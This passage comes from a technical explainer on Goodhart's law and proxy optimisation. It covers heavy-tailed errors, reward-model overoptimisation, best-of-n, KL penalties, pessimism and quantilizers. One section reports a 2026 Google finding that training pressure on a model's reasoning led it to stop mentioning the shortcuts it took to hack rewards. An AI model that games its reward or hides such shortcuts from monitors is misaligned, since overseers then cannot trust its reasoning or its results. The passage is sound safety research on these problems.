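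A predictor's scores can also include this correction already. If designs with a score of $m$ have an average true value of $m$, for every $m$, then the winner's true value matches its score on average, however many designs the firm compares. This is the calibration condition for weather forecasts, applied to values instead of probabilities. It is hard to check for high scores, where it matters most, because a firm with records of 1,000 past designs has only a handful with scores near the top.

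### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed errors can make a high proxy score nearly meaningless.

Suppose half of the designs are good, with a true value of 1, and half are poor, with a true value of 0. Two predictors score the designs, and their errors have the same variance, 3. One predictor's errors are normal, while the other's follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, under which an error twice as large is only about eight times rarer. The table gives the chance that a design is good, given its score.

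| Score | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 64% |
| 2 | 62% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 82% | 68% |
| 10 | 96% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 55% |

A score of 10 means an error of 9 if the design is good and 10 if it is poor. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 9 is about 24 times as likely as one of 10, so the score is strong evidence that the design is good. With heavy-tailed errors the ratio is only 1.5, so the score is weak evidence.

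If the firm tested both predictors on designs with ordinary scores, it would prefer the one with heavy-tailed errors, which is more informative up to a score of about 3. But that predictor scores about one design in 800 above 10. A search through a few thousand designs will almost always choose one of these, and that choice is only slightly better than a coin toss.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers keeping only the designs that score above a threshold, then raising the threshold. It works out what happens for several pairs of distributions of the true value and the error, when the two are independent.

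If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and true value among the remaining designs falls towards zero as the firm selects more strictly, but extremely slowly. If the standard deviation of the errors is a quarter of that of the true values, the correlation remains useful until the firm keeps fewer than about one design in 3,000. The average true value of the remaining designs keeps rising throughout.

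If the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential, the average true value rises and then levels off, because the amount by which a score exceeds a high threshold carries no information about the design. With power-law errors, which have heavier tails, the average true value rises and then falls back to the average of all designs, which is no better than choosing at random. When the true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the true values have the heavier tail, a very high score usually means a very good design.

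An overall correlation is a poor guide to any of this. For bounded true values and heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 may become counterproductive once the firm selects fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough and do not apply to unbounded true values. In one of their power-law examples, the decline began only when selecting about the top one in four million.

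### Benign, weak and strong forms

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sorts the possible outcomes by what happens to the average true value as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Average true value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | True values have the heavier tail |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero | Normal values and errors |
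| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Bounded values, exponential or power-law errors |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Very large errors mostly where true value is low |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" differently in the earlier paper, for any case in which the score and the true value become negatively correlated among the top designs. That includes the case in which the true value falls back to average, which counts only as weak in the table.

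The strong outcome in the table requires errors that depend on the true value. This is plausible, since the worst products, for example, might have the most erratic reviews. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but raising the threshold lowers the average true value without limit. Only the tails differ, with very large errors more common where the true value is very low. A firm that checked the average error and its typical size for each kind of design would not detect this difference.

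Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse another case in which errors depend on true values. The true values average 1 and can't fall below 0, and the largest errors occur when the true value is near 0. Among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average true value is close to $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a lighter error tail. With $\eta=1$ and a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 for $b=3$ and 0.0001 for $b=5$. The lighter tail gives the worse result here, so the weight of the tail isn't enough to predict the outcome when errors and true values are linked.

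With normal distributions, dependence matters much less. The expected true value is still proportional to the score, so a proxy that correlates positively with the goal over all designs remains worth optimising at every score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer what they have already seen. The proxy estimates user satisfaction but underestimates this drift. Over 100,000 candidate settings, the proxy and the true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available setting had 56,539. They present the example as suggestive, and its parameters are invented, but it shows that optimising a proxy can select a very poor option even when the proxy correlates well with the true goal.

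### A turning point

If true value rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, the firm would like to know whether it can fall only once. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to the same question and a predictor picks the one with the highest score. They rescale the scores so that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winning score $u$ then has probability density $nu^{n-1}$, which shifts towards 1 as $n$ grows. If answers with score $u$ have an average true value of $r(u)$, the winner's average true value is

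$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Suppose the true value equals the score up to 0.9 and is zero above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring answers have found a flaw in the predictor. The integral then gives

$$f(n)=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.9^{\,n+1}.$$

| Answers compared, $n$ | Average winning score | Average true value | Chance that the winner is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.405 | 10% |
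| 2 | 0.667 | 0.486 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.492 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.443 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.285 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.952 | 0.104 | 88% |

The true value peaks at three answers, and by ten it is lower than that of an answer chosen at random. The winning score keeps rising, so it doesn't show this decline.

With a better predictor, the user can search more answers before the true value peaks. If only the answers with the top 1% of scores are worthless, the true value peaks at 0.81, with nine or ten answers. If only the top 0.1% are worthless, it peaks at 0.94, with 31 answers. Making the flaw a hundred times rarer lets the user search only about ten times as many answers before the peak.

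Khalaf and colleagues' theorem covers methods with a single setting $\theta$ for the strength of optimisation. Let $p_\theta(u)$ be the density of the chosen score. The theorem requires that increasing $\theta$ shifts probability towards higher scores, meaning that $p_{\theta_2}(u)/p_{\theta_1}(u)$ increases with $u$ whenever $\theta_2>\theta_1$, and that the derivative of $\log p_\theta(u)$ with respect to $\theta$ is continuous and increasing in $u$. If both conditions hold, as they do for best-of-n, the average true value either moves in one direction as $\theta$ increases or has exactly one turning point.

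That allows the true value to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For a smooth $r(u)$, the pattern depends on the two ends of the scale. If the true value increases with the score among the lowest-scoring answers and decreases among the highest-scoring ones, optimisation first raises the true value and then lowers it.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for every bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the true value is 1 for scores below 0.2 and for scores between 0.8 and 0.99, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then gives an average of $0.2^n+0.99^n-0.8^n$. This average falls from 0.39 at $n=1$ to 0.38 at $n=2$, rises to 0.82 at $n=15$ and falls to 0.37 at $n=100$, so it has two turning points. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n when $r(u)$ has a single peak, as in the worked example.

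El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar complication with log-normal errors. In their numerical calculations, the true value rose, fell, and then rose above its earlier peak, although they doubt that the computation is reliable. A user who sees the true value start to fall therefore needs to know something about the shape of $r(u)$ to be sure that the best point has passed.

### Measurements on language models

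AI developers optimise proxies on a large scale. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its scores to select a language model's answers or to train the language model further. Developers had often noticed that optimising too much for these scores made the answers worse, but measuring the effect would have required a great many human judgements.

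To avoid the expense of human judges, Gao and colleagues in 2022 used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" score as the true value and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. As they optimised a language model's answers against these proxies, the gold score first rose and then fell.

They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the reference policy, here the language model before optimisation. For best-of-n it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score followed

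$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

for best-of-n, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Divergence grows so slowly with $n$ that a peak at 100 answers would put the return to zero at about 5 million. For reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, the fitted curve was $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$.

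Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

Independent normal errors can't explain these declines, because with such errors the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship stops holding outside the range where it was learned. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces absurdly long answers.

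Length is probably not the whole explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

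*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies, which had 0.6 to 4 billion, chose among up to 8,192 answers.

Their theory treats the true values of the answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the optimised policy has a divergence of at most $K$ and the proxy has learned from $M$ comparisons, the gain in true value is at most

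$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The data set the second limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the others. Once the optimiser has found the best of the answers that the data cover, it has nothing more to go on.

In the experiments, the peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Collecting more data therefore raises the peak slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some of the tests with noisy preferences, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than the slow growth.

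The theory also allows for a proxy that scores each answer at its expected true value given the data. With such a proxy, searching too far would waste effort but do no harm. The declines that other researchers measured therefore suggest that real reward models overrate some of the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds.

All of these experiments use a model as the judge, so they measure the gap between a proxy and that judge and miss any gap between the judge and what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters may also choose answers that only appear to do what the raters asked.

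### Training that hid the shortcuts

A proxy can improve while the true objective gets worse, and Google reported a possible case in October 2026. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, which is raising its score in unintended ways, such as by taking shortcuts. If training also puts pressure on the reasoning, the model can learn either to take fewer shortcuts or not to mention them.

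Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates how training affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

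In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that the pressure caused it to stop mentioning them. It is less clear that shortcuts became more common, since the solution features are also a proxy. Google's run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

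### Where more optimisation kept helping

Optimising a proxy harder does not always reduce true value. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for declines in small simulated worlds, such as grids where an agent moves around collecting rewards. They varied the size and type of world, drew a true reward at random, and created proxies ranging from near copies of it to unrelated rewards. True reward declined in 19.3% of their 30,400 results. In the rest, the strongest optimisation gave at least as much true reward as any weaker setting.

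Their explanation is geometric. Imagine a person in a field who wants to get as far north as possible, but steers by a score that gives 2 points for each metre east and 1 for each metre north. The score rises fastest if the person heads roughly east-north-east, which also takes them north. Then they reach a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. Following it south-east still raises the score, because each metre east adds 2 points and each metre south loses only 1. The person therefore moves south, away from the goal, until the fence ends.

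If the score instead gave 2 points for north and 1 for east, the person would turn north-west at the fence and keep making progress. A reinforcement learner faces similar boundaries because it has a limited number of steps to divide among its possible actions. Whether the true reward falls depends on how closely the proxy's direction matches that of the true reward and on which boundaries the learner meets. Consistent with this, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward was less likely to fall when the proxy was close to it.

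The 19.3% figure depends on how the worlds and proxies were sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often real systems decline. It shows that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimised without a decline, at least in small worlds with a fixed set of actions. Language models can produce far more varied outputs, which gives an optimiser more chances to find one that the proxy badly overrates.

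Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. They argue that developers cannot tell a harmful gap between proxy and goal from a harmless one unless they can describe it mathematically, that severe failure under strong optimisation is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The paper reports no measurements of its own. Karwowski and colleagues' results count against severe failure being the default everywhere, but not against it being common in more capable systems.

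Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that the breaking point can sometimes be predicted. They chose their best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for searches of up to 60,000 answers. However, they could measure the gold score directly, which a developer with only the proxy cannot do. They also used GPT-3 models, which they considered too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

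## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimised

A developer who can't find every flaw in a proxy can still limit how far the proxy changes behaviour. Usually, the developer starts from a reference policy they already know to be acceptable and restricts how far the optimiser may move from it. The reference policy could be a language model before optimisation, or the way a firm's engineers choose designs now.

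### A price on departure

Many training methods maximise the proxy score minus a penalty for departing from the reference. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the new policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference's probability, and $r(y)$ for the proxy score. The objective is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

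The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much extra score a given departure has to earn. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each extra point of score makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. When $\beta$ is very large, the policy stays almost the same as the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy almost always gives the highest-scoring answer that the reference could give. A smaller $\beta$ means more trust in the score, just as a smaller $\lambda$ means more trust in the prediction in ski rental. Khalaf and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$, so their larger $\lambda$ means more trust.

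The KL divergence is an average over the new policy's own answers, so an action that the policy seldom takes adds little to it, even if the reference almost never takes that action. Suppose the reference does something disastrous once in a billion decisions. A new policy does it once in a hundred and otherwise copies the reference. The divergence is only

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\log 0.99\approx 0.15.$$

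The new policy makes the disaster ten million times as likely, yet its divergence is smaller than that of best-of-two sampling, which has a divergence of 0.19 and can at most double the probability of any action.

A KL penalty can produce such a policy if the proxy badly overrates the disaster. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the disastrous action scores 16 points more than everything else. The optimised policy then takes it about 1% of the time, rising to 57% at 21 points and 99% at 25. Doubling $\beta$ to 2 doubles the score gap needed for the same effect, so a large enough $\beta$ protects against errors of limited size. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit, and Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that these errors can still lead to reward hacking under a KL penalty.

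### Best-of-n and two variants

Applying the formula exactly to a language model would require adding up probabilities over every possible answer, and there are far too many answers to do that. Sampling methods avoid this by working with a few answers at a time.

In best-of-n, an answer can win only if the reference produces it in one of the $n$ draws, so no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference. With $n=10$, the disaster above would happen at most once in 100 million decisions. The drawback is that a user who draws more answers in the hope of finding a good one also puts more trust in the proxy.

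*Soft best-of-n* draws and scores $n$ answers like ordinary best-of-n, but then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is an answer's proxy score. Suppose three answers score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. With $\beta=0.1$, the method picks them 1%, 18% and 81% of the time. With $\beta=1$, it picks them 26%, 34% and 40% of the time. As $n$ grows, the results approach those of the KL penalty with the same $\beta$, so drawing thousands of answers no longer means trusting the proxy completely. However, the user must now choose both $n$ and $\beta$.

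Khalaf and colleagues introduce *Best-of-Poisson*, which has only one parameter, $\mu$. It draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result. For $\mu=2$ it compares three answers on average, but 14% of the time it takes the first answer it draws, and 32% of the time it compares four or more. Unlike $n$, $\mu$ can take any positive value. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome is almost the same as with a KL penalty. For the same average score, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher.

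This means Best-of-Poisson achieves nearly the highest proxy score possible for a given KL divergence, but the user wants true value. In the earlier example, where the top-scoring tenth of answers are worthless, best-of-two returns one of them 19% of the time. The KL-penalised policy with the same average proxy score returns one 22% of the time, because it puts more probability on the highest scores.

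### Finding the turning point

If the true value rises with optimisation and then falls, the best setting is at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues' *HedgeTune* algorithm looks for it using a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles $u$ between 0 and 1, and estimates the average true value $r_t(u)$ at each percentile. It then solves for the setting at which a little more optimisation would change nothing. For best-of-n the condition is

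$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

A larger $n$ moves probability from low scores to high ones, so the factor $1+n\ln u$ is negative for low scores and positive for high ones. In the example with the worthless top tenth, the equation reduces to $1/(n(n+1))=0.105$. Its solution, $n=2.62$, rounds to 3, the peak found earlier. For soft best-of-n, the corresponding condition is that the true value and the score have zero covariance on average, where each covariance is computed over the answers drawn for a question, weighted by their chances of selection.

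Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on a proxy with an artificial flaw. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post with a small language model and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy agreed with those scores except among the best summaries, where it scored better ones lower. Even when the flaw affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\beta$ achieved about 10% higher expected reward than best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50.

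For a more realistic test, they trained proxies with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, labelled the comparisons, and its scores served as the true reward. They flipped 25% of the labels at random in half of the data sets to imitate disagreement among human raters. The proxies then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was worse with noisy labels and more apparent with less training data. Where the true reward rose and then fell, the tuned methods reached its peak, and soft best-of-n stayed close to that level as $n$ increased.

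Some of the proxies were misleading from the start, so the best hedge in those runs was to ignore the proxy and return a random answer from the reference. In a few other runs, the true reward fell or stayed flat as $n$ grew and improved only at large $n$, so a user who stopped at the first decline would have missed the gain.

HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for its calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a more expensive reward model or a language model acting as judge, but any mistakes that the proxy and the judge share then go unnoticed. Developers who have only preference data can instead try several settings and compare the results. Either way, the method produces one setting for all questions, although the proxy may fail much earlier on some than on others. If the true value has more than one turning point, which the turning-point theorem was meant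 to rule out, solving the equation may give the wrong one.

### Combining proxies, and learning them from labels

A developer with some true scores can also use them to decide which proxies to trust. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends soft best-of-n to several models. Each candidate answer gets a weighted sum of the models' scores, including the reference model's estimate of how likely the answer is. The algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the true reward on a calibration sample. A weight can be negative, which is useful if a proxy is wrong more often than chance.

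Wang and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation. The reference model alone was right 63% of the time, or 66% if it always gave its most likely answer. The proxy was artificial, so they could set its accuracy. The weighted combination generally did better than either model alone. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, and the combination still benefited from it. When they ruled out negative weights, accuracy fell only to the reference model's level.

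In a second test, on school maths problems, four small language models rated one another's answers. The calibration again used 200 questions. The table gives the average accuracy on the remaining questions, grouped by the model that wrote the answers.

| Source of the answers | One answer, no selection | Best of the best-of-n methods | Calibrated weights, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
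| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement came from selecting among answers. Calibrated weights added at most about three further points, and nothing when the strongest model wrote the answers.

Combining proxies helps most if they make different mistakes. Wang and colleagues show this with a simple model of yes-or-no questions, in which the proxies' log-odds are normally distributed. Suppose each proxy is right 69% of the time. Ten combined are right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 75% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more proxies never raises accuracy above 76%. Reward models trained on similar data may well share errors, so adding more of them could give a false sense of safety.

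Whether a usable proxy can be learned from labels depends on the range of possible true objectives. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a learner that is given questions, several answers to each from the reference policy, and labels marking which answers are acceptable. For a new question, the learner must pick an acceptable answer from a fresh set. Their method learns to compare answers in pairs, then runs a tournament among the candidates.

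They prove that this is possible exactly when a quantity called the *alignment dimension* is finite. Given $d$ questions (repeats are allowed) with two answers each, there are $2^d$ ways to label one answer in each pair acceptable and the other unacceptable. The dimension is the largest $d$ for which there are questions and answers such that every labelling matches a possible objective.

Suppose the learner knows that answers are acceptable up to some unknown length. The longer answer in a pair can never be the only acceptable one, so the dimension is 0, and the learner can pick the shortest answer without training. If the rule might instead be a minimum length, the dimension is 1, and the learner needs labels to find out which rule applies. If any set of answers might be acceptable for any question, and there are infinitely many questions, the dimension is infinite and labels for old questions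 don't help with new ones.

The reference policy must also produce acceptable answers often enough. If at least 10% of its answers are acceptable, 47 candidates are enough to include an acceptable one with 99% probability. Hanneke and colleagues assume that each answer is either acceptable or not. They also assume that the true objective is among those the learner considers, so the theorem doesn't cover a learner that considers only wrong objectives.

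### Pessimism about unusual answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what a user can guarantee knowing only the proxy's average accuracy. They assume a limit on the mean squared error over the reference's answers,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy and $r^*$ the true reward. The guarantee also depends on *coverage*, which is how well the reference covers the answers of some better policy $\pi^*$ that the user would like to match:

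$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If the reference gives correct answers 1% of the time and $\pi^*$ gives only those correct answers, then $C=100$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a true reward closer than about $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ to that of $\pi^*$, so a smaller $C$ is better. For $C=100$ and $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$, the limit is 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

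For best-of-n, they bound the shortfall by two terms. Apart from constants and a logarithm, these are

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

More draws make it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, so the first term shrinks. The second term grows because best-of-n can make the proxy's errors up to $n$ times as likely. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score, and nothing else scores as high. The mean squared error is then only 0.0001. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 10% of the time, and best-of-10,000 63% of the time.

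Even with the ideal $n$, the shortfall can be of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, ignoring the other factors, that means 0.01 instead of 0.001. If the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is small for every answer, not only on average, best-of-n with the right $n$ comes close to the best possible guarantee.

Their own method, *inference-time pessimism*, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence,

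$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Squaring the ratio makes rare actions expensive. Best-of-two has a $\chi^2$ divergence of 0.17. For the policy that raises a disaster from one in a billion to one in a hundred, the figure is about 50,000, although its KL divergence was below that of best-of-two. The policy that maximises the proxy score minus $\beta$ times this divergence multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a weight,

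$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Answers scoring below the threshold $\tau$ get zero weight, and above it the weight rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

1. Draw a large number of answers from the reference, score them, and find the $\tau$ for which their average weight is 1.
2. Calculate the largest weight that any answer could have, which is the weight for a perfect score.
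3. Go through a second batch of answers one at a time. Accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, and return the first one accepted.

With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.02$, the threshold is 0.8 and the largest weight is 10. An answer that scores 0.9 has a 50% chance of acceptance, and the search takes about ten answers on average. No answer becomes more than ten times as likely as under the reference. Thousands more available answers wouldn't change this, because $\beta$ alone sets how far to trust the proxy.

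For any fixed $\beta$ and a large enough $n$, the shortfall is at most of order

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Choosing $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes the three terms equal and gives the best possible guarantee up to a constant. Performance that starts above the bound can still fall as $n$ grows, but not below the bound. The user seldom knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$, so in practice $\beta$ also has to be tuned.

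Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (school maths problems), the maths and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and MATH (harder maths problems). A small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote the answers, and four reward models served as proxies. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the model's unselected answers, with pessimism first and best-of-8,192 second.

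| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the reported error ranges are clearly separate in only one, GSM8K with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n gave worse answers than no selection. The comparison also favours pessimism somewhat, because pessimism used its best $\beta$ while best-of-n used a fixed and very large $n$. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps are small because these tasks mark answers only as right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible in that case.

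### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which MIRI announced in 2015, needs no estimate of the proxy's accuracy. It ranks the reference's actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. With $q=1$ it copies the reference, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions the reference might take.

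Suppose that each action $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a)\ge 0$ that the proxy leaves out. MIRI's example is a system that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes each action at most $1/q$ times as often as the reference, so

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

With $q=0.1$ the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the reference distribution, and with $q=0.01$ it is at most a hundred times. If ordinary trading strategies cause a crash once in a million trades, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000 trades. This worst case occurs when all the hidden harm comes from the top tenth of actions.

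Best-of-ten also makes no action more than ten times as likely, so it has the same tenfold limit on hidden harm. But its average score is only at the 91st percentile, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer. Taylor proves that no strategy with the same limit can have a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer.

The table applies the methods to the example with the worthless top tenth. Each method uses the setting that gives it the highest true value, which a user could find only by knowing about the flaw. The last column shows the value the same setting would achieve if the proxy were exactly right. Pure maximisation would then approach 1.

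| Method and setting | True value with the flaw | True value with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.38$ | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-Poisson, $\mu=1.9$ | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Best-of-n, $n=3$ | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Inference-time pessimism, $\beta=0.245$ | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.44$ | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The quantilizer does best here because it treats all actions in its top fraction alike, so it puts less weight on the extreme scores where the flaw lies. A flaw elsewhere on the scale could change how the methods rank.

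The bound on hidden harm also depends on what the proxy leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilizers have the best possible guarantee if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but only good up to a limit. If the effects can also be arbitrarily good, copying the reference is the only strategy with any guarantee. Suppose 90% of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the top-scoring 10% have a hidden loss of 9,000. The reference looks safe because its average hidden effect is zero, but a 0.1-quantilizer loses 9,000 every time.

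The limit weakens when a quantilizer makes a series of decisions. If it picks from the top tenth at each of five steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as the reference would. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Applying the rule once to whole plans restores the tenfold limit, but leaves much less room to improve each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the hidden harms of different steps are independent in a suitable sense.

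Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the reference. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and a standard optimiser learned to make the robot lean until it fell over. In another, a car between two hills had to drive to the finish, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right, and the optimiser kept the car on the right-hand hill. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

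The quantilizers beat the optimisers on all three tasks, but only the strictest quantilizer ($q=0.01$) did much better than plain imitation of the demonstrations, and only on the robot task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The theorem assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, but Carey's systems had to learn that behaviour from a limited number of recordings. For example, the top tenth of the 380 pinball games is only 38 games.

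### Whether the reference is safe

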